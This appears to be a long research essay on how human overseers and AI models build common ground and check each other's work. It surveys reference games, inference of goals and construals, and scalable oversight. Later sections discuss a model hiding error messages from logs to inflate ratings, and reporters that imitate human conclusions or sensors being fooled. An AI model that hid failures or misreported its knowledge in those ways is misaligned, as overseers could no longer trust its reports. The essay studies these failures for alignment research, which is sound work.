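Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, got a very different result for pairs of models. They used GPT-5 with low reasoning and a grid of ten abstract figures. The director sent a single description, the matcher picked a figure, and both were told whether the choice was right. The director and matcher then swapped roles. Each figure came up five times over 50 turns.

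Human pairs improved from 81 to 93 percent accuracy, and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. GPT-5 pairs improved from 56 to 99 percent, but their descriptions stayed long, at 58 words in the first block and 56 in the last. If the two copies had succeeded only because they had the same habits, they should have been accurate from the start. They apparently learned from what had happened earlier in the game, which Zeng and colleagues say GPT-5.2 can't do. This game was also easier to keep track of, because it had no sequence to follow and gave feedback after every figure.

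Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 started at 54 percent and reached only about 70 percent. People usually compared a figure to something, such as an ice skater. GPT-5 mostly described triangles and angles, and when it played with a copy of itself, only 5 percent of the descriptions relied on comparison alone. People and GPT-5 generally reused more of a description's wording if it had worked the last time, but success made no clear difference when GPT-5 was describing figures to a person.

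Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its messages short and shorten them as the game went on. With this prompt, it might begin with "leaping dancer" and a list of body parts and later write only "leaping dancer." Two copies of GPT-5 given the prompt became both brief and accurate. Mixed pairs became as brief as human pairs and slightly more accurate than before, but were still much less accurate than human pairs. The prompt did more to make GPT-5 seem human, as people took it for a person 59 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent without the prompt.

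The researchers suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the shapes before they can agree on names for them. For example, GPT-5 may call a figure a "leaping dancer" when its partner sees a man falling over. This fits the results from games without communication, in which copies of a model matched each other easily but a person and a model probably matched no more often than chance. A developer therefore can't test a model with copies of itself and assume that it will understand an overseer equally well.

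High scores can also mislead when models converse differently from people. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had copies of three models play PhotoBook, a game in which partners each see three photographs and chat to find out which ones they share. Pairs of GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 out of 18, close to the human average of 16.6. But GPT-4.1 used 800 words in about 15 turns, compared with 338 words in 74 turns for people.

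The models also copied each other's guesses. Each player has separate answers, so copying helps only when both players' correct answers are the same, which was true in 37 percent of a sample of rounds. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher out of 6 in those rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 higher. A warning not to share guesses reduced GPT-4.1's difference to about 0.3. Without the warning, two players could agree on an answer that neither had checked against the photographs.

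### A puzzle with and without a shared view

An overseer usually wants to get something done, not just name things. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. A helper saw a pattern of four tiles and told a worker how to build it from a set of 24. Each of the four puzzles used the same four tiles in a new arrangement. Half the participants played the helper and half the worker. In half the games, the helper also saw pictures of the worker's progress.

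Pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the helper could see the worker's progress. But they did not improve from one puzzle to the next, with or without the pictures, even though the tiles were the same.

When people can't see a partner's work, they usually compensate by asking more questions and making more corrections, but these pairs did less of both. In one game, GPT-4.1 was the helper and couldn't see the board. The person placed a tile and asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 truthfully replied that it couldn't see the person's progress, but it went straight on to the next tile instead of asking the person to describe the board.

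GPT-4.1 also failed to apply earlier corrections in later puzzles. One person had it place a cream tile with horizontal lines and then rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle it placed the same tile unrotated, and the person had to correct it again. A human worker would probably have remembered the rotation, or at least asked about it.

The people adapted more than the model did. GPT-4.1 moved tiles by code numbers that its partners didn't have, and mentioned them in its messages. Some people began using the numbers too, typing, for example, "put ID0 on 0,0." This was a sort of pact, but a lopsided one, because the person had to remember what the numbers stood for or ask for a list, while GPT-4.1 kept writing full descriptions alongside the numbers. The study had ten people in each combination of role and view and only one model, which was already old, so the results are more useful as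 examples of what can go wrong than as estimates of how often it does.

Poelitz and colleagues also cite a finding by Corti and Gillespie that people are less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believe their partner is an AI. Some of the failures in mixed pairs may therefore be due to the human partner.

### Training models to make pacts

People shorten their descriptions partly because talking takes effort. Extra words take a model no such effort, and preference training tends to make its answers longer. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to be brief. A version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote four descriptions of the same picture, and a second model tried to pick out the picture from each description. The researchers then trained the first model to prefer the shortest successful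 description to any that was longer or had failed.

They then tested the model with human listeners, who chose among four pictures. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 percent shorter and its success rate rose by about 15 percent. With abstract figures, messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. Both parts of the training were necessary. A model rewarded only for success wrote messages that grew 7 percent longer during the game, and a model rewarded only for brevity wrote short messages that were hard to understand.

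This is the best evidence that a person and a model can come to share short names for things. But the model always described and the person always chose, so the evidence covers only one direction of the conversation. At first the model couldn't describe different abstract figures differently, so the researchers had to use human-written descriptions to adjust how it processed images. That supports the suggestion that partners need to see the shapes in similar ways before they can agree on names for them.

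*Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) uses a similar game without pictures. Both partners see the names of four similar household items, and the speaker has to identify one without using its name. For example, they might describe a dustpan as "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into." Each item comes up six times. Human speakers used fewer words each time and listeners understood them more often, as in the games with pictures. Off-the-shelf models didn't shorten their descriptions, even though the game didn't require them to interpret images.

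To teach models to shorten repeated references, the researchers searched 2,000 television scripts for things that a character first described at length and later mentioned more briefly. They trained the models to prefer the long version for the first mention and the short version for later ones, because a listener can't understand a shorthand before it has been established. They also taught the models to write a special marker before mentioning something again. In a game they hadn't been trained on, the models shortened their messages by up to 26 percent as the game went on, and the listener understood them increasingly well.

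The listener was GPT-4o-mini, so the test doesn't show that people would have followed the shorthand. The human results also look a little better than they should, because Hua and colleagues left out the 35.5 percent of participants who kept changing their descriptions. They reasoned that some had misread the instructions and thought they had to make changes, but some may have been poor at settling on shared descriptions.

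Another approach is to keep a record of the pacts outside the model. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) describes a program that keeps three lists: names the partners have settled on, names still under negotiation and names they have ruled out. Given one description, the program picked the right figure on its first guess 42 percent of the time, about half as often as a person did. It also only receives descriptions and can't ask questions. But an overseer could read the lists and correct a wrong entry, which she can't do with what a model has inferred from the conversation.

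### What a text-only model could agree on

The models that failed with baskets, abstract figures and puzzle tiles could all see them, so sight is not enough for common ground, as the interaction view holds. Sight can still help, since pairs solved more puzzles when the helper could see the board. None of the games with pictures included a text-only model. Someone would have had to describe the baskets to it first, and that person would have chosen which features to mention. Two people make that choice together when they work out a phrase like "scary rodent".

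A text-only model can make a pact about what to call anything that both partners can read, such as a clause in a contract. It can also make one about a physical object if the text it receives keeps track of that object. If the overseer says, "the bracket slid, so let's call it the slider," the model could add this name to the bracket's entry in the scene description and use it for the rest of the day. This only requires remembering the name and reusing it, which models can learn to do from television scripts.

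But the pact would be only as reliable as the camera software. If a second bracket arrived and the software swapped the two entries, the model would keep using the name "the slider" but move the wrong bracket.

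## How a model's picture of what people notice affects what it infers they want

Even if the overseer and the model agree on what to call everything on a workbench, the model can be wrong about what she wants done with it. Suppose a glass jar stands near the front edge all afternoon, and she works beside it without moving it. She may want it there, or she may not have seen it because a toolbox blocks her view. The jar's recorded position is the same in both cases. A model that assumes she saw the jar will conclude that she wants it there.

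Instructions and feedback are ambiguous in the same way. If she types "leave everything as it is," she is approving the bench as she pictures it, and her picture may not include the jar. Psychologists call such a picture a construal. It is the simplified version of a situation that a person acts on, and it leaves out whatever they missed.

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), by the cognitive scientist Mark Ho and colleagues, tested how people form construals by having them plan routes through mazes. The researchers measured which obstacles people attended to, for example by asking them to recall where the obstacles had been. Data from 825 participants fitted a theory called value-guided construal, on which people include a detail only if it improves their plan enough to be worth the effort. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive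 biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, write the value of a construal *C* in a situation *s* as

value(*s*, *C*) = *V*(*s*, π_*C*) − |*C*|,

where π_*C* is the best plan for someone who sees only the objects in *C*, *V* is how well that plan works in the real situation, and |*C*| is the number of objects. For example, a driver overtaking a car needs to keep track of that car and of any other car in the passing lane. Including a third car, parked at the roadside, would cost effort without changing the plan, so the theory predicts that she will ignore it.

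### Sharing juice with a child

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that AI systems need to understand the world through the same concepts as people before we can align their values with ours. One of their examples is a young child who watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child believes the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult may both want to share the juice fairly but disagree about which division is fair, because the child doesn't yet have the adult's concept of volume.

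A person and a model could both say "the same amount" and mean different things. Rane and colleagues think people can usually assume they mean the same thing by a word like "apple" because they have had similar experiences with apples, and that they work out remaining differences by interacting. The researchers doubt that people can yet assume this about an AI system.

The juice example also suggests that full agreement on concepts isn't required. An adult who knows how the child judges amounts can pour the juice into two identical glasses, and both will be satisfied. The adult has to know the child's concept but doesn't have to adopt it. Similarly, to serve an overseer who has overlooked the jar, a model has to consider that she might have, but it doesn't have to overlook the jar itself.

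### The long way round

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. A woman walks the long way to work, although there is a shortcut. Before seeing this, an observer thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she dislikes the shortcut and, independently, a 0.3 chance that she has noticed it. If she has noticed it, she takes the long way with probability 0.9 if she dislikes the shortcut and 0.1 if she doesn't. If she hasn't noticed it, she always takes the long way.

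An observer who simply assumes that she noticed the shortcut calculates

P(dislikes | long way) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

An observer who allows for her not having noticed first works out how likely the long way is in each case. It is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 = 0.97 if she dislikes the shortcut, and 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73 if she doesn't. The result is then

P(dislikes | long way) = (0.2 × 0.97) / (0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.73) = 0.194 / 0.778 ≈ 0.25.

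This observer has learned little about her tastes but has good evidence about what she knows. The chance that she missed the shortcut has risen from 0.7 to 0.9.

Watching her for longer doesn't correct the first observer. Suppose she takes the long way again the next day, and that she either knew about the shortcut on both days or on neither. The first observer's estimate rises to 0.95, while the careful observer's stays at about 0.25. Telling her about the shortcut is much more informative. The careful observer's estimate then rises from 0.25 to 0.75 if she still takes the long way, and falls to 0.04 if she takes the shortcut.

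The answer also depends on how noticeable the shortcut is. If the chance that she noticed it were 0.9, the careful observer would put the probability that she dislikes it at 0.54. A model that misjudges what people notice will therefore misjudge what they want, even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

A model can also assume too much ignorance. An observer who is certain that she missed the shortcut will stay at 0.2 no matter how often she avoids it. In the workshop, a model that made this mistake would keep moving a jar that the overseer had deliberately put near the edge.

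### Inferring the goal and the construal together

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give a general version of this calculation. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out a person's goals from their behavior. The goals take the form of a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each outcome. Given a record ζ of what the person did, the standard method calculates

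P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*) P(*R*).

To find P(ζ | *R*), it asks how likely someone with those goals would be to act this way if they knew what every action would really lead to. Rane and colleagues write these real consequences as *T*. They then add a second unknown, *T̃*, for the consequences that the person has in mind:

P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) P(*R*, *T̃*).

The likelihood is now the product, over all the person's steps, of the probability that someone with goals *R* and picture *T̃* would take that step. Summing the results over all possible pictures gives the probability of each goal, as in the shortcut example.

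They illustrate the difference with the example of Alice, who wants a coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realize that the building is unlocked, she goes to the fast-food place, and an observer who doesn't consider that she may not know this will think she prefers the fast-food place.

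Rane and colleagues simulated people like Alice in three small grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some knew they could walk through notches, which are light-colored gaps in the blocks, and others treated every block as solid. The hardest person to interpret preferred pink but ignored the notches. She could reach pink without them in only one maze, so she went to yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow. The method that inferred both her construal and her preference got the preference right, because someone who preferred yellow would have gone there in all three mazes.

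No method could work out her preference without the one maze in which she could reach pink. In the other two, a person who ignores the notches goes to yellow whichever goal she prefers.

The researchers also give an upper limit on how much worse the standard method can do. The gap between the two methods' performance on the real task is at most

[γ · |*R*|max / (1 − γ)²] · max ‖*T* − *T̃*‖₁,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much later rewards count, |*R*|max is the size of the largest reward, and the last term is the greatest mismatch between the real and imagined consequences of any action. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises γ / (1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900. Mistakes about what people notice could therefore be very costly in long tasks, although an upper limit doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

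### What 100 people concluded

Rane and colleagues showed 100 people the same routes and asked whether each walker realized they could use the notches and whether they preferred pink. In the hard case, 70 percent correctly said the walker preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98 or 99 percent got the preference right. People's answers about preferences correlated at .97 with the answers from the method that inferred construals, and at .76 with those from the standard method.

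These correlations rest on only four cases. The instructions also helped participants by explaining that notches are hard to see and that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who isn't paying attention to the notches. Even so, 30 percent got the hard case wrong. The experiment shows that people can allow for what someone else missed when they are told to consider it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

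The standard method, which ignores attention, cannot always compensate by inferring an odd preference that leads to the same behavior. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice, then looked for rewards, including a bonus for driving on ice, that would make a fully attentive driver behave the same way. The best match drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes never reached its destination. It also largely avoided one of two icy patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often.

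They then tried to recover what simulated drivers tended to overlook. In street scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, they could do this from about 12 minutes of driving per driver. In a simpler grid world, a tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to detect than a tendency to ignore traffic cones, because hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that the simulated drivers mostly paid attention to parked cars anyway.

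No human drivers took part, and the method took the drivers' goals as given. An overseer's model would have to infer both what she wants and what she has noticed. Rane and colleagues did infer both, but their simulated people could have only two construals, which the researchers had programmed in. An overseer at a real bench could miss many more things than those two construals cover.

### What language models assume about people

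Unlike these specially written programs, a language model has no such calculation built in, so its assumptions about people have to come from training. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at .94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices correlated with that rule at only .48. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o came closer to what people had chosen.

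GPT-4o was much closer to people when it had to judge someone's preferences from their choices. It ranked 47 choices among groups of candies by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy, and its ranking correlated at .97 with people's. They agreed because people also tend to interpret others' choices as rational. An overseer may therefore find a model's mistaken explanation of someone's behavior natural. However, these tasks listed every option, so they don't test whether a model allows for people overlooking something, and the models date from 2024.

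Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, come closer to the workshop problem. They gave open models written planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, in which a simulated person had false beliefs about the starting situation and had told a robot only some of her goals. For example, she might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand, but mention only the first. The models had to name all her goals, given the real situation, the situation as she believed it to be, and the plan she expected the robot to follow.

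The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found between 44 and 75 percent of the unstated goals, depending on the type of task. Gemma-4-26B found between 30 and 49 percent. The text stated the person's construal, so the models didn't have to infer it, but they still missed many of her goals. Some of those goals may have been impossible to infer, since a plan can have results that the planner doesn't care about. The study gives no human score for comparison.

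None of the models asked questions on their own, but the prompt had told them to name the goals immediately. When the researchers instructed them to ask questions first, Gemma found more of the unstated goals in all five types of task, and twice as many in the tasks with blocks (66 percent instead of 33). Qwen found slightly fewer in four of the five, and more often added goals that the person didn't have. Another language model played the person and sometimes gave wrong answers. At other times it listed every goal, so part of Gemma's gain may come from copying.

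Even a model that can see what people do often misjudges what they want. According to *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts images, correctly identified about 63 percent of people's preferences between options and 52 percent of their preferences about sequences of actions.

### Learning values from similar cases

Concepts also affect how a model generalizes from feedback. If an overseer scolds a robot for stealing candy, she expects it to avoid stealing a bicycle too. A simple learner might predict the penalty for a new action by multiplying the penalty it received by how similar the two actions are. If it received a penalty of 10 for stealing candy and rates stealing a bicycle as 0.8 similar, it predicts a penalty of 8. But if it judges similarity by shared words, it might rate stealing a bicycle at only 0.2 and buying candy at 0.8. It would then avoid buying candy,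 with a predicted penalty of 8, more strongly than stealing a bicycle, with a predicted penalty of 2.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the actions for morality and nine other qualities, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. People and language models also rated how similar the actions were. The researchers then gave a simple learner one model's similarity ratings, let it choose among 25 of the actions with people's ratings of those actions as its reward, and tested it on the other 25.

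Learners with more human-like similarity ratings generally chose better among the new actions. For morality, the correlation between how human-like the ratings were and the average reward was .63. The learner also improved when the researchers gradually shifted a model's ratings toward people's, which supports a causal role for the ratings more strongly than the correlation does. But human-like ratings were a poor basis for learning a meaningless reward (the length of each description), and they didn't help learners predict how difficult people would find new actions.

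Wynn and colleagues' results are mixed on their other claim, that human-like ratings also make learning safer. By their main measure, learners that were more human-like took slightly more bad actions during training for four of the ten qualities, including morality and compassion. The safety benefit appeared mainly after training, with the new actions.

Nine chatbots, including text-only versions of Llama 3, also chose the actions directly. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, and those with more human-like similarity ratings earned little more reward (a correlation of .1). These models had evidently learned how people would judge such actions before the task, so they had little left to learn from it.

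### Whether text models already have the concepts

That result supports people who expect the grounding problem to disappear as text models improve. They argue that because text reflects the world, a model trained on enough of it should acquire human concepts, including concepts of what people value. Developers could then use those concepts to specify what an AI system should do.

In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (2020), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong treats symbol grounding as a practical problem. He imagines a detailed encyclopedia in Linear A, an undeciphered ancient script. Its readers are as stuck as Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary, but a short text in both Linear A and English would make the whole encyclopedia usable. The bilingual text can be short because the encyclopedia's writers lived in the same world as its readers. If the encyclopedia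 were random symbols, a translation that made sense of it would have to supply all the information.

Armstrong would ask what a system's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, rather than whether they are grounded. For example, it makes sense to trust someone's report of how many people are in a room when they are in the room and you are not, but usually not the other way round. Perfect grounding would mean always trusting their report as much as your own best estimate, which is too much to ask of anyone. Similarly, an overseer could rely on a model's use of "fragile" in every context she has tested, but not on its use of "where she wants it" when something blocks her view.

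In the same essay, Armstrong predicted that models trained to predict text would level off at about human ability, because they could imitate human writing without understanding the world behind it. Models have since passed that level in some fields, though developers now train them to do much more than predict text. The practical test doesn't depend on whether this prediction was right.

Steve Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that might work like brains, raises a different difficulty. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2025) looks for the innate reactions in the hypothalamus and brainstem that contribute to people's social behavior and moral intuitions. On this account, people learn their concepts during life, and the innate circuits must respond to a concept such as a friend being treated unfairly without any label showing which learned pattern stands for it.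 In the Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, Byrnes argues that because of this problem, whatever produces a sense of fairness or a desire for revenge must be far more complicated than existing proposals.

Byrnes is writing about brains and brain-like systems, but the difficulty shows that a system can have a concept without its goals being connected to it, and the optimists tend not to separate the two. For example, a text model might correctly answer that the overseer hasn't seen the jar and still leave the jar where it is.

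A related objection is that a system pursuing a goal stated in words may be under pressure to change what the words mean. "Ensure human flourishing" is easier to achieve if "flourishing" comes to mean something less demanding. Defenders of text models reply that this can happen only if the part of the system that pursues the goal also controls how the words are interpreted. That reply is reasonable for a model that only predicts text, but less reassuring for a system that learns from an overseer's approval, since she can judge only what she notices. She would be as pleased if the system pushed the jar behind the toolbox, where she can't see it, as if it moved the jar away from the edge.

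### Instructions that would tell these views apart

Some instructions wouldn't help settle the disagreement. Following "Move anything fragile away from the edge" requires only general concepts and a list of positions, so a text-only model should manage it. Failure would be strong evidence against the view that text is enough, but success would show little about whether the model understands a particular person.

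The request "Put everything back the way I like it" is a better test because the model has to infer her preferences from what she has done. Researchers could give it two records of the same afternoon, both with the jar near the edge. The toolbox stands between her and the jar in the first record and at the far end of the bench in the second. A model that accounts for what she could see should treat the jar's position as evidence of her preference only in the second record, and even there the evidence is not conclusive.

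The wording of the record would matter too. If it includes the statement "the operator cannot see the jar," the model needs only to know that people don't choose what they are unaware of, which it could easily have learned from text. If it gives only the coordinates and heights of the jar, the toolbox and her eyes, the model has to work out what she can see. If a text-only model could do this reliably, including with glare, a turned back or a closed drawer, that would be strong evidence against the view that such knowledge requires perception. If it succeeded only when told what she couldn't see, the optimists would be right that it had the concept, but the answer to Armstrong's question about contexts would be discouraging. To address the difficulty that Byrnes raises, the researchers would need to check what the arm does with the jar as well as what the model writes about it.

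"Leave it," typed as the arm stops beside the jar, is harder to interpret. She may mean that the jar should stay near the edge, or she may think it is somewhere safe. If the record doesn't show which, better general concepts won't help. The model could reply, "The jar is four centimeters from the edge, behind the toolbox. Should I still leave it?" If she says yes, her answer is about the jar's real position, so the model has much better evidence that she wants it there.

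## How an overseer can check a model when the two have different evidence

The overseer can tell the model what she wants by answering its questions, such as whether the jar should stay near the edge. She also has to check whether the model has done it, and each of them has evidence that the other lacks. She can see the bench, while the model has only written descriptions of it. The model receives logs that she never opens, such as a record of the force on the arm's gripper. Suppose the arm moves the jar and the log shows a sudden jump in force of a kind that usually means cracked glass, but the jar looks fine from where she stands. If she approves the work, she rewards a move that may have broken the jar.

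### Rewarding work that looks good

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's preferences. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed what this method teaches when people see only part of what the model did.

In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. A person judges the work from a log. The assistant can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure.

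Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing both programs is worth 11. If an attempt to install CUDA fails and the error is visible, the total is −4. Suppose a hidden failure lowers the total to −5 and an attempt succeeds half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person thinks the two explanations are equally likely, so she rates the work at ½(1) + ½(−5) = −2. The averages are then as follows.

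| What the assistant does | What it is really worth | What it looks worth |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | ½(11) + ½(−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors | ½(11) + ½(−5) = 3 | ½(11) + ½(−2) = 4.5 |

Training on her ratings therefore favors hiding errors, although this is the worse choice. This happens even though she already suspects a hidden failure half the time. With these values, training favors hiding errors until she suspects a hidden failure five-sixths of the time, or about 83 percent.

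More suspicion can also do harm. Suppose CUDA would install successfully only one time in ten. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, which earns 1 point, because trying to install CUDA would average −2.5. But if the person is 90 percent sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure, she will value stopping at −4.4. Training then favors a visible attempt that will probably fail, because −2.5 is the higher score.

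Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation, in which the model gets better ratings by leading people to overestimate its work, whether or not it intends to. They call the other overjustification, in which the model gives up real value to keep people from underestimating its work. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if what the person sees depends only on what happened, and not on chance, at least one of these faults appears whenever training favors an inferior way of working over the best one.

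One possible remedy is to train the model with an explicit account of what the person couldn't see. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated people whose beliefs they knew exactly. This method found the best behavior in three of four tests, while the ordinary method failed in all four. They consider one of the three successes luck, because the feedback didn't contain enough information to identify the best behavior. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant arranged to hide errors, so one can't tell from ratings of logs how much the person minds the hiding. Real people's beliefs would also be much harder to specify, for the same reasons that it is hard to infer their wishes from their behavior.

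Lang and colleagues also mention combining ratings that take little effort and use partial evidence with some that take more effort and use all of it. In the example, suppose the person opens the complete record for a share *q* of the logs that don't mention CUDA, and rates the rest as before. A hidden failure then gets an average rating of −2 − 3*q*. Hiding errors no longer benefits the model when this average falls below −4, so she would have to open just over two-thirds of those records. If she gave −20 to every hidden failure she found, opening just over one in nine would be enough.

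Giving the model senses would not solve these problems, because Lang and colleagues already assume that the model sees everything. A camera could prevent some of a text-only model's other mistakes, such as moving the wrong object, but it would also give the model more evidence that the overseer hasn't seen.

### Asking the model what it has evidence for

The overseer could ask the model, "Is the jar cracked?" Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why she might not get a useful answer. "Latent" knowledge here means what a model has evidence for but people can't observe.

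*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. One of those plans might let a thief tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after it has gone. The system must somehow represent the tampering to predict that video correctly. Its developers therefore add a "reporter," a part trained to answer questions using the system's internal states. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the right answers.

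A reporter could be a direct translator, which converts the system's own picture of events into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so they score equally well in training, but they disagree in the hard cases, which are the ones people need to ask about. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

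In the workshop, a direct translator would say the jar is probably cracked, because the force on the gripper jumped, while a human simulator would say it isn't, because a person looking at the jar would think it was intact. Training on visibly shattered jars wouldn't show the overseer which kind of reporter she had.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. No feedback-based training method that depends only on the model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof doesn't show that such training usually fails, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internals. Honesty here means only that the model reports what it believes, so if the camera software has mistaken a hinge for the bracket, an honest text-only model will report the wrong position for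 the bracket.

Giving the model senses would not reduce this problem. The system in the vault already has a camera, and Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding more sensors, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor. Senses do affect whether the model has the evidence. Without a microphone, even an honest workshop model can report only that it has no record of a scrape.

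Giving both parties the same data may not be enough either. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone sends its operator all the data from its camera and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with lasers. The operator can't interpret the LiDAR points, so the drone's AI may estimate distances much more accurately than the operator can.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues treat such limits as central. They name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and verification limited by expertise. The unopened gripper log is a problem of attention, and the LiDAR points are a problem of expertise. The person rating the CUDA log has to reason about what it would have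 looked like if the assistant had simply stopped. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that cognitive and social scientists have a major role in alignment, which seems right for problems that a better sensor on the model would not change.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a partial answer. Its system must state in ordinary language the hidden causes it relies on, and training penalizes statements whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. The statements must also help the system predict correctly, which should discourage explanations that merely sound good. The proposal covers only knowledge that the system can put into words, such as the fact that a jar is cracked, and may not cover some patterns in a force log.

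### What text, screens and cameras each allow

The medium also affects how easily two parties can check each other. According to Clark and Brennan, people try to minimize their combined effort, so they choose whichever way of checking takes the least effort in their medium. The table applies Clark and Brennan's eight features of media to an overseer and a model.

| Feature | Meaning | Text chat | Adding a shared screen or a camera feed |
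|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | They share the same physical surroundings | No | A screen gives them a common display, and a camera gives the model part of her view |
| Visibility | They can see each other | No | A camera may show her to the model |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | No | No change without sound |
| Cotemporality | Each receives messages roughly as the other produces them | Yes | Slow updates weaken it |
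| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Usually not | She can point at something while the model writes |
| Sequentiality | Their turns stay in order | Yes | Pictures may lag behind messages |
| Reviewability | They can go back over earlier messages | Yes | Only if the system saves the pictures |
| Revisability | They can change a message before sending it | Yes | Not for live pictures |

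Face-to-face conversation has the first six features but lacks the last two, so text chat has some advantages over it. The overseer can scroll up to see exactly what she asked for, which she couldn't do with speech.

But Clark and Brennan also count the effort of producing and understanding messages. When two people type to each other, the work of writing discourages long messages. A model can produce pages of log without that effort, so the work falls on the overseer, who has to read them. She could review the gripper log at any time, but it adds nothing to their common ground until she does.

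A camera feed gives the model evidence about the bench but doesn't show the overseer how the model has interpreted it. A shared screen could show her the latest scene description, with the object that the arm is about to move outlined in red. The outline would serve much the same purpose as pointing, and a text-only model could use it by naming the object for other software to outline.

Gergle et al. (2004) note in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* that designers have to choose which images to send, from what angle, in how much detail and how often to update them. In experiments on shared views, pairs finished tasks 30 to 40 percent faster when both people could see the work, but even a small delay in the picture removed much of the benefit. An outline on the overseer's screen might therefore mislead them about an object that is still sliding if the outline is based on a scene description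 several seconds old.

### How pilots and controllers manage

Pilots and air traffic controllers must understand each other despite having very different evidence. A pilot sees the cockpit instruments and the sky, while a controller in a radar room sees symbols for many aircraft on a screen. They communicate by radio in largely standard phrases, pilots repeat instructions back, and the facility records everything. This suggests that overseers and models need agreed checks more than shared perception.

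Evidence from air traffic control supports this view well. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of recordings, with 13,089 controller messages, from eight American facilities that guide aircraft near airports. Only about 1 percent of pilots' read-backs contained an error, such as the wrong heading or radio frequency.

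The check was less reliable than this figure suggests. When a read-back contained an error, the controller missed it or nobody corrected it 40 percent of the time. At these rates, about ten of every thousand read-backs would contain an error, and four of those errors would go uncorrected. Pilots also gave a full read-back to only 60 percent of messages. Training and the predictability of the messages must therefore account for much of the low error rate.

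Errors became more common as controllers put more information into a message, and Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) report that other studies from the 1990s found the same. Such errors can have serious results. AOPA's *Mistakes and mitigations* describes a study of flights that strayed from their assigned altitude, in which miscommunication or a wrong read-back contributed to 27 of the 187 cases outside airline and military flying.

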